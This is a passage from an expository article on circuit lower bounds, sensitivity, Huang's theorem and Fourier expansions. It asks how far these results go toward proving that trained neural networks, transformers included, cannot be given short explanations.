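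Wu and Wang (2026) set out the steps in *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting*, beginning with a problem whose yes-answers can be guessed and verified in about 2ⁿ steps but not in 2^(n/2). Such problems exist by a classical theorem. For an input of length n, the whole verification can be written as a logical formula with slightly more than 2ⁿ three-variable clauses, and a small circuit produces any clause from its number. Let F(i) be the i-th bit of the first assignment that satisfies the formula. F is in E^NP because an NP oracle can help find that assignment bit by bit.

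Now suppose F had a small circuit. Someone could guess this circuit, make three copies of it, one for each variable in a clause, and attach them to the clause-producing circuit. The combined circuit takes the number of a clause and outputs 1 if the assignment violates that clause, so the assignment satisfies the formula exactly when the circuit never outputs 1. Checking this by trying every clause takes about 2ⁿ steps, which is too slow to contradict the classical theorem. But if an algorithm could count the inputs on which a circuit outputs 1 in far fewer steps, it would solve the original problem in less time than the theorem allows. So if such an algorithm exists for circuits of a given size, F has no circuit of roughly that size.

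In *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*, Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) used a variant of this method to prove that a function in E^NP needs n^(2.5−ε) gates at depth two, for any ε > 0. For a decade, the best lower bound had been just below n². Their algorithm estimates how often a combination of two such circuits outputs 1, and it is only slightly faster than trying every input. It fixes most of the input bits, which turns all but about n^(2−ε/2) gates into constants. Each setting of the fixed bits leaves a different circuit, and there are too many settings to analyse one by one. However, the remaining circuits fall into comparatively few types, which the algorithm can process in advance and look up.

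Nag extended the method to wires in August 2026. For every c > 0, some function in E^NP needs about n³/log¹² n wires at depth two, even if the circuit is correct on only a ½ + n^(−c) fraction of inputs. The bound holds at every sufficiently large input length.

| Depth-two result | Function | What it counts | Lower bound | Accuracy required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hajnal and others | inner product of two n-bit strings | gates, small output weights | 2^(n/2) divided by a power of n | exact |
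| Forster | inner product of two n-bit strings | gates, small hidden weights | 2^(n/2) divided by a power of n | exact |
| Kane and Williams | Andreev's function | wires, any weights | about n^2.5 | ½ + ε |
| Chen and colleagues | a function in E^NP | gates, any weights | n^(2.5−ε) | exact |
| Nag | a function in E^NP | wires, any weights | about n³ | ½ + n^(−c) |

Neither of the last two results implies the other. A gate can have up to about n wires from the inputs, so a lower bound of n³ wires implies only about n² gates, while a lower bound of n^2.5 gates implies only about n^2.5 wires. Andreev's function is also far more explicit than the functions in E^NP. Those are defined using an exponentially long search, and no one would expect training to produce anything like them.

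### Why so little is proved at greater depth

A language model has dozens of layers or more, so depth two covers only the simplest explanations. At depth three, the strongest gate bound that *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* cites for small-weight threshold circuits is again Kane and Williams's, about n^1.5. For larger constant depths d, Nag cites an older theorem that parity needs n^(1 + c^(−d)) wires for some constant c > 1, so the exponent falls towards 1 as the depth grows.

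Lower bounds are harder to prove at depth three partly because the rectangle argument depends on the hidden gates reading the input directly. A gate in a second hidden layer reads other gates, and the region where it outputs 1 can be as complicated as inner product. Also, Goldmann, Håstad and Razborov proved that any depth-two threshold circuit with arbitrary weights can be converted to a depth-three circuit with small weights and polynomially more gates. A superpolynomial lower bound for small weights at depth three would therefore imply one for arbitrary weights at depth two, where the best known lower bound is n^2.5.

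Lower bounds for ReLU networks are no easier to prove, because these networks can simulate threshold circuits at about twice the depth. Krishnan and Mossel conclude that if no ReLU network of a given depth and polynomial width computes a Boolean function, then no polynomial-size threshold circuit of about half that depth computes it either. A proof that greater depth makes ReLU networks with a yes-or-no output more powerful, however deep they already are, would also give lower bounds for TC0 that complexity theorists have been unable to prove for decades.

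Their own depth bound avoids this because it concerns exact real-valued outputs. Each of the n input bits corresponds to one of the first n primes, and the network must output the square root of the product of the primes whose bits are 1. For example, the input 101 gives √(2·5). A network of constant width and depth n + 1 can compute this function, and any network of width w and depth d that computes it must have w^d at least proportional to 2ⁿ.

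The choice of activation function can also change the exponents. A sigmoid gate replaces the step with a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* gives a depth-three sigmoid network for parity whose number of wires grows only in proportion to n, which is fewer than any constant-depth threshold circuit for parity can have. With small weights and a clear margin between the two outputs, sigmoid and threshold circuits of the same depth differ in size by at most a polynomial factor. Exponential lower bounds therefore carry over between them, but a bound such as n^1.5 doesn't automatically carry over. Obtaining the same exponents for depth-three sigmoid networks required reworking most of Kane and Williams's proof.

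### Circuits of any depth

Until autumn 2026, the known lower bounds were weaker for circuits of unlimited depth whose gates have two inputs each. The best bound for a function computable in polynomial time was about 3.5n gates, according to *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2026). Any function that depends on all n of its inputs needs at least n − 1 gates just to read them.

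In October, OpenAI's fast algorithm for logical formulas refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Through Williams's route, it also gave the first lower bound that grows faster than n, showing that some function in E^NP needs at least a constant times n√(log n) gates. The √(log n) factor arises because the algorithm analyses a circuit of s gates in time 2^(O(s/√log s)), which stays below 2^(n/2) as long as s is at most a small constant times n√(log n). Wu and Wang extended the result to circuits that may also use AND and OR gates with any number of inputs, with a bound weaker by a factor of log log n.

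On 24 November 2026 OpenAI posted *The matrix multiplication exponent is nine fourths*, which also contains a superlinear bound for a far simpler function. Element distinctness asks whether all the words in a list are different. As Go Check Yourself (2026), in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, states the result, take a list of 2^w words of 2w bits each, which makes N = 2w·2^w input bits. For some η > 0 and all sufficiently large w, every circuit for this task has more than

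(N·w^η − 3N)/4

gates. Since w is roughly log₂ N, this is of order N(log N)^η. OpenAI's proof gives no numerical value for η, only that it is positive. It cannot be more than 1, because a circuit can sort the words and compare neighbours with a number of gates proportional to N log N.

OpenAI derived the bound for circuits from one for tensor networks. Each vertex in these networks has three edges and holds a small table of numbers. To evaluate a network, one assigns a value to each edge, multiplies the matching table entries, and sums the products over all possible assignments. OpenAI argued in prose that circuits translate into such networks, but its computer-checked proof covers only the networks. Go Check Yourself, a group that rebuilds and checks computer proofs, has since verified the translation in the proof checker Lean. A circuit with s gates becomes a network of at most N + 3s +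 2 vertices, so a superlinear bound for networks implies one for circuits. By the group's account, the complexity theorists Or Zamir and Ryan Williams drew attention to this consequence in New Scientist on 4 December and called it the breach of a long-standing barrier.

Element distinctness is even in AC0, because a shallow circuit with about N² gates can check that every pair of words differs in some bit. In a follow-up, Weis used OpenAI's network bound to obtain a language in uniform AC0 that needs on the order of N(log N)^η gates. Zhou (2026), in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*, proved similar bounds for particular encodings of the satisfiability problem.

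These results are a great advance for complexity theory, but "output 1 if no two words are the same" is already a complete explanation of element distinctness. Every explicit function has a short program by definition, because a function counts as explicit when someone can state a short rule for it. A lower bound for an explicit function can therefore prove that one explanation language is much less concise than another, but not that the function has no short explanation in any language.

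Researchers have made more progress on circuits that compute polynomials using addition and multiplication gates. Chukhin and colleagues had proved that at least one of two statements is true. The first is that a function in a class contained in E^NP needs Boolean circuits of nearly the largest possible size. The second is that VP ≠ VNP, the counterpart of P ≠ NP for polynomials. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP on 23 November. The second statement is therefore true, and the theorem leaves the first undecided.

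### Shallow circuits of AND and OR gates

An OR of ANDs of ORs is a natural form for an explanation made of rules. For four decades, the strongest lower bounds for such depth-three circuits had the form 2^(c√n) for a constant c, and *Optimal Shallow Circuits for Majority* (2026) still described the search for a harder function as open. On 23 September, OpenAI posted *Beyond the Square-Root Exponent for Depth-Three Boolean Circuits*, which gives an explicit function that needs more than 2^(c√n) gates for every constant c. The title and date are from the references of *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026).

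Nikolai Chukhin soon improved the bound and extended it to every constant depth. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (Li and Zhong, 2026) then raised it to 2^Ω((n log n)^(1/(d−1))) at depth d, which is 2^Ω(√(n log n)) at depth three. One of the paper's hard functions, a relative of inner product, takes three strings x, y and z and outputs the sum mod 2 of zᵢ₊ⱼxᵢyⱼ over all i and j.

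A much larger depth-three lower bound would also give a lower bound for deeper circuits. Leslie Valiant showed that any circuit with a number of gates proportional to n and depth proportional to log n can be converted to a depth-three circuit with 2^(O(n/log log n)) gates. A lower bound above that size would rule out all such circuits for the same function, but the current exponent, √(n log n), is far below n/log log n.

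Constant-precision transformers compute functions in AC0, so these bounds apply to them in principle, but the root in the exponent makes the bounds useless at realistic depths. At depth 100 and with 20 million input bits, (n log n)^(1/99) is about 1.2, and a bound of 2^1.2 is fewer than three gates.

### Pseudorandom functions and hidden explanations

In the 1990s Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich identified a reason why lower bounds for TC0 are hard to prove. Many lower-bound proofs find a property that no function computed by a small circuit has. Razborov and Rudich call such a proof natural if a noticeable fraction of all functions have the property and an algorithm can test for it in time polynomial in the length of the function's truth table.

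The depth-two argument for inner product, for example, needs only that +1s and −1s nearly cancel in every rectangle, which follows if the table's largest singular value is small. An algorithm can compute this value efficiently, and it is small for almost every table, so the argument applies to nearly every function.

Pseudorandom functions are the obstacle to a natural proof against TC0. Anyone who knows a pseudorandom function's secret key can evaluate the function quickly, but without the key no feasible algorithm can distinguish its outputs from coin tosses. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold constructed one in TC0. Its key is a list of secret numbers, one for each input bit and one extra. The function multiplies the extra number by the numbers for the input bits that are 1, then raises a public number to the power of that product in a suitable finite group.

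If no function in TC0 has a given natural property, the test for that property rejects the pseudorandom function for every key but accepts a noticeable fraction of truly random functions. The test therefore breaks the pseudorandom function. So if secure pseudorandom functions exist in TC0, as most cryptographers believe, no natural proof can show that a function lies outside TC0. The test takes time exponential in n, so the pseudorandom function has to withstand attacks that long, but its designer can make the key much longer than n. Williams's approach does not seem to produce a test of this kind, which is one reason complexity theorists have pursued it.

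Pseudorandom functions also show that a function can have a very short explanation that nobody can feasibly find from its behaviour, or even detect. For example, if a pseudorandom function has a 256-bit key and 40-bit inputs, a program of a few thousand bits, including the key, can produce its entire truth table of about 1.1 trillion entries. A random table of that size almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Yet someone who had both tables but not the key would have no feasible way to tell which was which.

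Interpretability researchers also have the network's weights, so they can copy the key if it appears there in readable form. Ordinary training on examples of the function's inputs and outputs would not produce such a network, because a network that learned to predict the outputs would have broken the pseudorandom function. A developer who knew the key could still build one.

The barrier rests on cryptographic assumptions, and some cryptography is now in doubt. On 25 November 2026, Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that AI companies almost certainly had unpublished results casting doubt on cryptography. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said that the newer US post-quantum standards are unaffected. Naor and Reingold's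 function relies on the difficulty of problems that older cryptography also uses, so it may not be secure. Other candidate functions in TC0 rely on problems about high-dimensional lattices, as the main post-quantum standards do. The announcement reports no weakness in those problems, and the barrier needs only one secure candidate.

### From a million tokens to a trillion parameters

To estimate how far these bounds are from large models, we can start with an input of a million tokens. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, each token takes 17 bits, so the input takes 17 million bits. The nearest input length N covered by the element distinctness theorem is about 20 million bits, or 1.2 million tokens. This is the case w = 19, where the input is a list of 524,288 words of 38 bits each.

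If η were 1, its largest possible value, the formula would give 4N, or about 80 million gates. With η = ½ it gives about 7 million, fewer than the 20 million needed to read the input. The result is negative when η is below 0.37. The theorem also holds only for sufficiently large w, and nobody has shown that 19 is large enough. So it guarantees no lower bound at this length, and 80 million is a generous estimate.

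A dense network with 10¹² parameters uses each of them at least once for every token, so it performs about 10¹⁸ multiplications for a million tokens. Each multiplication takes hundreds of gates, but even if it counted as one, the network would be more than ten billion times larger than the generous bound. Nothing proved about general circuits rules out an equivalent circuit of 100 million gates.

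Proving that a circuit of 10¹⁸ gates cannot be made much smaller would require a lower bound of about N^2.5. Chen and colleagues have reached that exponent, but only for depth two and for a function that no network is likely to learn. The incompressibility claim requires the bound to hold at the depth of a real model or more, for the function the model has learned, and with some errors allowed. For circuits of unlimited depth, the strongest proven bound for a function that can be described in one sentence is N times an unknown power of log N, and it applies to circuits that compute the function exactly.

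## Sensitivity: how many input bits an explanation must mention

Lower bounds for general circuits are hard to prove, but much simpler arguments work for two common kinds of explanation: a list of the input bits that settled a single decision, and a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about single bits. If changing a bit would change the answer, both must mention that bit.

### Reasons for a single decision

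The sensitivity of a Boolean function f at an input x is the number of single-bit flips of x that change the output. The maximum sensitivity, s(f), is the largest value over all inputs, and the average sensitivity, I(f), is the mean. The influence of a bit is the fraction of inputs at which flipping that bit changes the output. The influences of all the bits add up to the average sensitivity, since both totals count the pairs of an input and a bit where flipping the bit changes the output, divided by the number of inputs.

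For example, the majority function on five bits has sensitivity 3 at 11100, because turning any of the three ones into a zero changes the output, while turning a zero into a one does not. At 11111 its sensitivity is 0. The 20 inputs with two or three ones each have sensitivity 3, and the other 12 have sensitivity 0. The average is therefore 60/32, or about 1.9, and each bit has an influence of 0.375.

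A certificate for an input x is a set of its bits whose values force the output, whatever the other bits are. Researchers who explain individual classifier decisions call this a sufficient reason. For the input 11100, the three ones form a certificate. *Bounds for Hardness Condensation in the Query Model* (2026) defines the certificate complexity C(f) as the maximum, over all inputs x, of the size of the smallest certificate for x.

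Every certificate for x must contain every bit to which f is sensitive at x. If a certificate left out such a bit, the output would have to stay the same when that bit was flipped, but by sensitivity it changes. A sufficient reason for the decision at x therefore has at least as many bits as the sensitivity of f at x, so C(f) ≥ s(f). For parity, every sufficient reason must list all n bits, because flipping any one of them changes the output.

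For other functions this bound can be far too low. Majority has sensitivity 0 at 11111, but a certificate there needs three ones. With 1,001 bits, about 95% of inputs have sensitivity 0, yet every certificate has at least 501 bits, because if only 500 are fixed, the other 501 can still determine the majority.

The average can also hide rare cases. The AND of twenty bits has sensitivity 20 when all the bits are 1, and any reason for that output must list all twenty. But the function's average sensitivity is only about 0.00004.

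### Huang's theorem

A function might have low sensitivity at every input and still need long explanations, for instance because its output changes only when several bits change together. To allow for this, the block sensitivity, bs(f), is the largest number of non-overlapping sets of bits, at any one input, such that flipping all the bits in any one set changes the output. Noam Nisan and Mario Szegedy asked whether some fixed power of the sensitivity always bounds the block sensitivity. For almost thirty years, the best known bound was exponential in the sensitivity.

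Huang (2019), in *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture*, settled the question by proving that

deg(f) ≤ s(f)².

Here deg(f) is the degree of the polynomial in the input bits that equals f on every input and has no squared variables. For example, the AND of three bits is x₁x₂x₃, which has degree 3.

The short proof treats the 2ⁿ inputs as the corners of an n-dimensional cube, with an edge between any two that differ in one bit. Craig Gotsman and Nati Linial had shown that it is enough to consider functions of full degree n. Such a function f never agrees with parity on exactly half the corners, so if the corners are split into those where f agrees with parity and those where it disagrees, one group contains more than half of them. Parity changes along every edge, so f changes along an edge exactly when both ends are in the same group. It remains to show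 that in any group of more than half the corners, some corner has at least √n neighbours in the group.

Huang's proof uses a matrix with a row and a column for each corner. The entry for two neighbouring corners is 1 or −1, and every other entry is 0. Huang chooses the signs so that the square of the matrix is n times the identity, which makes half the eigenvalues √n and half −√n. Deleting fewer than half the rows and the matching columns always leaves a matrix with an eigenvalue of at least √n. That eigenvalue can't exceed the largest number of neighbours that any remaining corner has among the other remaining corners, so some corner has at least √n such neighbours.

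Other bounds follow. Avishay Tal had proved that bs(f) ≤ deg(f)², which gives bs(f) ≤ s(f)⁴. To bound the certificates, take any input and choose non-overlapping sets of bits, each as small as possible, such that flipping any one set changes the output. Continue until no further set exists. The sets form a certificate, because if flipping other bits could change the output, those bits would contain another set. There are at most s(f)⁴ sets. Each has at most s(f) bits, because after flipping the whole set, flipping back any one of its bits restores the output. So C(f) ≤ s(f)⁵.

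A decision tree, the flowchart mentioned above, reads one input bit at a time, uses each value to choose the next bit, and gives its output on reaching a leaf. Its depth is the largest number of bits read on any path. The bits read on a path form a certificate, so the depth is at least C(f). Gatis Midrijanis had shown that some tree for f has depth at most a constant times deg(f)³, and with Huang's theorem this bound becomes a constant times s(f)⁶.

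The exponents in these bounds are high. If s(f) = 10, the degree is at most 100, but the bound on certificates is 100,000 bits and the bound on depth is on the order of a million questions. For a function of 1,000 bits, only the bound on degree is useful.

Huang notes that the bound on the degree is the best possible. One function that reaches it takes 100 bits in ten groups of ten and outputs 1 when every group contains at least one 1. Its maximum sensitivity is 10, and every decision has a ten-bit reason, either a 1 from each group or a whole group of zeros. But its degree is 100, and a tree's depth is never less than the degree, so any tree for this function must read all 100 bits on some inputs, even though each decision has a short reason.

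Huang's theorem applies to functions defined on all 2ⁿ inputs, and *Certification complexity of Boolean functions* (2026) points out that it fails for some partial functions, which are defined only on certain inputs. Suppose the only possible inputs are the string of 1,000 zeros, with output 0, and strings of the same length with exactly 500 ones, with output 1. Changing one bit never turns one possible input into another, so the sensitivity is 0 everywhere. Yet a certificate for the string of zeros needs 501 bits. If an explanation of a language model has to hold only for ordinary text, it explains a partial function, so Huang's theorem does not bound its length.

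### Trees and shallow circuits for the whole function

The size of a decision tree as an explanation of the whole function is its number of leaves, L. For every tree that computes f,

I(f) ≤ log₂ L.

A fraction 2⁻ᵈ of all inputs reach a given leaf of depth d. The sensitivity at each of those inputs is at most d, because the d bits on the path form a certificate. The average sensitivity is therefore at most the sum of d × 2⁻ᵈ over all leaves. This sum is the entropy, in bits, of the leaf that a random input reaches, which is at most log₂ L for a tree with L leaves.

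For the majority function on 1,001 bits, about 5% of inputs have 500 or 501 ones. Each of these has sensitivity 501, and all other inputs have sensitivity 0, so the average sensitivity is about 25.25. Any decision tree for this function therefore has at least 2^25.25 leaves, or about 40 million. Certificates give a much larger bound. Every leaf has depth at least 501 and covers at most a fraction 2⁻⁵⁰¹ of the inputs, so the tree has at least 2⁵⁰¹ leaves.

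The argument from average sensitivity also works for trees that make a few errors. Changing the output at a single input changes the sum of all the sensitivities by at most 2n. A tree that is wrong on one input in a thousand therefore has an average sensitivity of at least about 23.25, and it needs nearly 10 million leaves. A single threshold gate computes the same majority exactly, with 1,001 weights of 1 and a threshold of 501.

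Shallow circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates have a similar limit. In 1997 Ravi Boppana proved that the average sensitivity of such a circuit, with S gates and depth d, is at most (c log₂ S)^(d−1) for some constant c. So any circuit of depth d for f needs at least

2^(I(f)^(1/(d−1)) / c)

gates. Parity has average sensitivity n, and for parity this bound has the same form as Håstad's. The average sensitivity of majority is about 0.8√n, which is enough to show that majority is not in AC0. At 1,001 bits and depth 3, however, the exponent is only about 5/c.

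### Low average sensitivity and long descriptions

A function with low average sensitivity nearly depends on only a few bits. Ehud Friedgut proved this in 1998, and Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, state the theorem as follows. For every ε > 0, some function g that depends on at most

2^(O(I(f)/ε))

input bits agrees with f on all but a fraction ε of inputs. Complexity theorists call a function of k of its input bits a k-junta. The bound does not involve n, so it would hold equally for a million input bits. But it grows exponentially. With an average sensitivity of 10 and an error of 0.1, the exponent is a constant times 100.

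Some functions need exponentially many bits. One example takes ten input bits as an address and another 1,024 as a table, and outputs the table entry at that address. Each address bit has an influence of ½ and each table bit an influence of 1/1,024, so the average sensitivity is only 6. A rule that ignores more than a fifth of the table is wrong on more than a tenth of all inputs, because it can be right about the ignored entries only half the time. Any junta that is right on 90% of inputs must therefore depend on at least 820 table bits.

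Unlike the address function, a random lookup table has no one-sentence description. Such a table might use 20 of 1,000 input bits and assign a random output to each of their 1,048,576 settings. Flipping one of the 20 bits leads to an unrelated entry, which differs half the time, so the average sensitivity is about 10. Any single decision can be explained by at most 20 input bits. But by the counting argument for truth tables, almost every such function takes about a million bits to describe in any language, plus 138 bits to say which 20 inputs matter.

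| Function | Average sensitivity | Certificate complexity | Leaves in the smallest tree | A short description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 1,001 bits | 25 | 501 bits | at least 2⁵⁰¹ | one threshold gate |
| Entry at a 10-bit address in a 1,024-bit table | 6 | 11 bits | at most 2,048 | one sentence |
| Random table on 20 of 1,000 bits | 10 | at most 20 bits | more than 100,000 | none below about a million bits |

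Majority is more than twice as sensitive as the random table, yet far easier to describe with threshold gates. A highly sensitive function needs large trees and large shallow AND/OR circuits, but it can still have a small threshold circuit or a short program. Low average sensitivity doesn't guarantee a short explanation in any of these languages.

### What transformers learn

Most Boolean functions on n bits have an average sensitivity close to n/2. Transformers tend to learn functions with much lower average sensitivity. Researchers began studying this tendency because of a puzzle about parity. Parity has small threshold circuits, and David Chiang and Peter Cholak built a transformer for it by hand in 2022, but attempts to train transformers on parity kept failing on longer strings.

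Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, attribute this difficulty to the way transformers combine positions. Attention averages over n positions, so changing one bit typically moves the result by an amount of order 1/n. A transformer can turn such a small difference into a different answer through layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size. When the numbers in a vector are almost equal, this step greatly magnifies the differences between them, but it also magnifies the effect of small changes in the weights.

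When a transformer computes a function f with outputs 1 and −1 on long inputs, even a tiny random change to its weights provably changes the output by a mean squared amount of at least about I(f)/n, up to a term that shrinks exponentially with the transformer's width. I(f)/n is 1 for parity and approaches 0 for majority as n grows. A transformer that computes parity on long strings is therefore an isolated point in weight space, and training is unlikely to find it.

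To test this, Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, ten times for each function and length. For parity, the effect of a small change to the weights grew steadily with length. For three other functions (majority, the first bit, and the mean of the bits), the effect was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew. They also trained models on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 inputs of random ten-bit functions. Across all 1,024 inputs, the models computed less sensitive functions than the originals, especially when trained on fewer examples. Parity became easy when the model wrote out the parity of each successive prefix, since each step then depends on only two bits. With this method, small changes to the weights still had little effect at lengths of about 300.

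Average sensitivity is not the whole story, however. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, study how many inputs have each level of sensitivity. They prove that a transformer with random weights, width D and L layers almost surely has at least

N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

inputs of sensitivity 0, for every sufficiently large input length N. Functions with fewer such inputs occupy zero volume in the space of weights. Parity is one of them, but so is the function that simply outputs the first bit, since its sensitivity is 1 at every input. Majority has exponentially many inputs of sensitivity 0, so the theorem does not exclude it.

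The theorem applies only when N is sufficiently large. A transformer with width 4,096 and 32 layers, the dimensions of the language model LLaMA 7B, would need about N⁵⁹ inputs of sensitivity 0. There are only 2ᴺ inputs, which is fewer than N⁵⁹ until N reaches about 535. The theorem therefore cannot apply to shorter inputs, and it does not establish that 535 is enough. The proof also assumes that layer normalisation can magnify without limit. Real software adds a small constant that prevents this. Kövér and colleagues show that with such a constant, a fixed transformer cannot compute any non-constant function with a fixed margin once the inputs are long enough.

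Their experiments used strings of 100 bits and models with two to six layers and widths from 16 to 1,024. They tested 500 transformers for each of four ways of choosing random weights, and found that the great majority of strings had a sensitivity of 0 or close to it. Models trained on 10,000 strings learned majority and the first bit perfectly but failed on parity. So models can learn the first bit at this length despite the theorem.

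The bias also appears outside transformers. Araya, Datres and Kutyniok (2025), in *Random Spiking Neural Networks Are Stable and Spectrally Simple*, proved a related result for spiking networks, whose units communicate in pulses. If such a network is wide and has random weights, its output usually stays the same when up to about √n of its n input bits change.

### Simple functions that are wrong

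A preference for low sensitivity can lead a model to the wrong function. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on inputs in which each bit had been flipped with some probability, kept the labels of the original inputs, and tested the models on clean inputs. When the function to be learned was the majority of three or five bits among 20 to 50, the median of 300 transformers trained on 2,000 examples did better than the best of 300 LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network. Transformers also learned the parity of four bits among 20 more often than LSTMs did.

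Parity and majority of an odd number of bits turn out to be special cases. For these functions, the best way to predict the label from a noisy input is to apply the function itself. For most functions the best predictor is a different and less sensitive one, because it averages over the clean inputs that could have produced the noisy one. Peters and colleagues show that for a random function on many bits, the average sensitivity of the best predictor is about

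(n/π) arccos(2p(1 − p) / (p² + (1 − p)²)).

With p = 0.2, this is 0.34n, compared with 0.5n for the function itself. In 3,200 runs on random functions of five to seven of ten input bits, transformers mostly failed to learn the true function, although their accuracy on noisy data was nearly the best possible.

Such failures could simply result from minimising error on noisy data. To isolate the effect of the bias, the researchers chose a function that outputs 1 when exactly three or four of eight relevant bits are 1. At p = 0.2, a much less sensitive function predicts its noisy data about equally well, and the transformers moved towards that function. When the researchers added a training term that rewarded sensitivity, the transformers could learn the true function, but only if the term's weight was carefully chosen.

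A model that has learned a function simpler than the rule behind its data may be easier to explain than that rule. But someone who knows the rule and assumes the model has learned it will explain the model incorrectly.

### Whether the bias makes networks easier to explain

Haris and colleagues measured how much each token influences the output of three large language models, GPT-2, Gemma-2B and RoBERTa. They used sequences of 256 tokens and measured a token's influence by the average size of the output's gradient with respect to it. Every token had some influence, but only five to ten had at least a tenth of the total each, and the first and last tokens consistently had the most.

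They contrast this with the 1,024 tokens that, by their calculation, Friedgut's theorem would allow. The comparison means little, because at most ten tokens can each have a tenth of the total influence. Still, five such tokens account for at least half the influence, a strong concentration in a text of 256 tokens. But these five tokens are not a sufficient reason for the output, since the other tokens may still be able to change it.

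Haris and colleagues also trained models to be more stable by rewarding them for giving the same output when random noise changes many tokens at once. A two-layer model of width 128 then learned addition modulo 113 in about 3,300 iterations instead of 4,500. A four-layer model of width 30, trained to predict the next token in Wikipedia text, reached 70% accuracy in 1,000 iterations instead of 4,000. They describe simpler functions as inherently more interpretable, but these experiments measured training speed and stability, not the length of any explanation.

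The bias makes some explanations shorter. If the output depends on few tokens in most texts, an explanation of a typical decision may need to mention only those tokens, and sensitivity no longer rules out a small decision tree. But a function can meet this condition and still have no short description, as the random table shows. Transformers can learn such tables, at least small ones. In experiments by Peters and colleagues, most models learned random functions of a few bits when the training data were clean.

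Much of the information stored in a language model probably has the same form. The answer to a question about someone's date of birth depends on a few tokens in the prompt. This low sensitivity keeps the explanation of each answer short, but no rule generates the dates, so a complete explanation of the model has to list them.

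## Fourier spectra: explanations as sums of parities

Parity is sensitive to every bit, so decision trees and shallow circuits of AND and OR gates need exponential size to compute it. In an explanation language built from parities, it takes one term. Every Boolean function can be written as a weighted sum of parities, called its Fourier expansion. This sum is a short explanation when a few terms make up nearly all of it.

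### The expansion and its weights

It helps to write bits as signs, +1 for 0 and −1 for 1, in both the inputs and the output. The parity of the bits in a set S is then their product, χ_S(x). Every function f of n bits equals exactly one sum of the form

f(x) = Σ f̂(S) χ_S(x),

where S runs over all 2ⁿ sets of input bits, including the empty set, whose parity is the constant 1. The Fourier coefficient f̂(S) is the average of f(x)χ_S(x) over all inputs. For a Boolean function, this is the fraction of inputs on which f agrees with the parity of S, minus the fraction on which it disagrees.

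Paraashar and Saurabh (2026), in *Fourier Entropy Bounds via Approximations*, define the degree of f as the size of the largest set with a non-zero coefficient, and the Fourier weight of a collection of sets as the sum of their squared coefficients. The weights of a Boolean function add to 1. A function is sparse if few of its coefficients are non-zero. The average sensitivity of f is the expected size of a set picked at random with probability equal to its weight.

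The majority of three bits, for example, is

½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − ½x₁x₂x₃.

For the input 1, 1, −1 this gives ½ + ½ = 1, the correct value. The function has four terms and degree 3. Each term has weight ¼, so three quarters of the weight is at degree 1 and one quarter is at degree 3. The average sensitivity is therefore ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1.5. Counting directly gives the same number, because six of the eight inputs have sensitivity 2 and the other two have sensitivity 0.

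### When the sum is short

If k terms carry all but a fraction ε of the weight, keeping only those terms gives a mean squared error of ε. The shortened sum is off by at least 1 wherever it has the wrong sign, so its sign is wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs. Listing 1,000 terms of degree at most five on 1,000 input bits takes about 50,000 bits, plus the coefficients.

Exact sparsity is too strict a requirement here. All 1,048,576 Fourier coefficients of the AND of twenty bits are non-zero, yet the constant term has all but about four millionths of the weight.

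Low average sensitivity keeps most of the weight on small sets. If the average sensitivity is I, at most a fraction ε of the weight can be on sets larger than I/ε. But that weight may still be spread over a great many small sets. For example, looking up a ten-bit address in a 1,024-bit table has an average sensitivity of 6. Each term is the parity of one table bit and some of the address bits, so the function has degree 11. There are 1,024 × 1,024 terms, each with a coefficient of 1/1024 or −1/1024, so no short list of them accounts for much of the weight.

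The Fourier entropy measures this spread. It is the sum of f̂(S)² log₂(1/f̂(S)²) over all sets S, and it equals 20 bits for the address function. Paraashar and Saurabh note that if the entropy is H, the terms with weight below 2^(−H/ε) account for at most a fraction ε of the total weight. At most 2^(H/ε) terms account for the rest. In 1996 Ehud Friedgut and Gil Kalai conjectured that the entropy of every Boolean function is at most a constant times its average sensitivity. Any function with low average sensitivity would then have an approximation whose length does not depend on n.

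The conjecture was still open in general when Paraashar and Saurabh wrote in November 2026, but *Fourier entropy of threshold functions and their compositions* (Shmalo, 2026) had just proved it for every threshold gate, with a constant below 8.937. For any function of m threshold gates, the constant is 11.238 + 3.4 log₂ m. These constants are too large to give a useful bound for the majority of 1,001 bits, whose average sensitivity is about 25. For ε = 0.2, the bound is 2^1,128 terms, more than the 2^1,001 that exist.

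Majority needs a long list. Its 1,001 degree-one terms carry about 64% of the weight, and reaching 80% takes more than 10¹⁶ terms. But the sign of the degree-one part is exactly the majority. So if an explanation may take the sign of the sum at the end, concentrated weight is enough to make a short explanation possible, but it isn't necessary.

### Shallow circuits and threshold gates

In 1989 Nathan Linial, Yishay Mansour and Noam Nisan proved that functions in AC0 have nearly all their weight at low degree. For a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with s gates and depth d, the weight above degree t is at most

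2s · 2^(−t^(1/d)/20).

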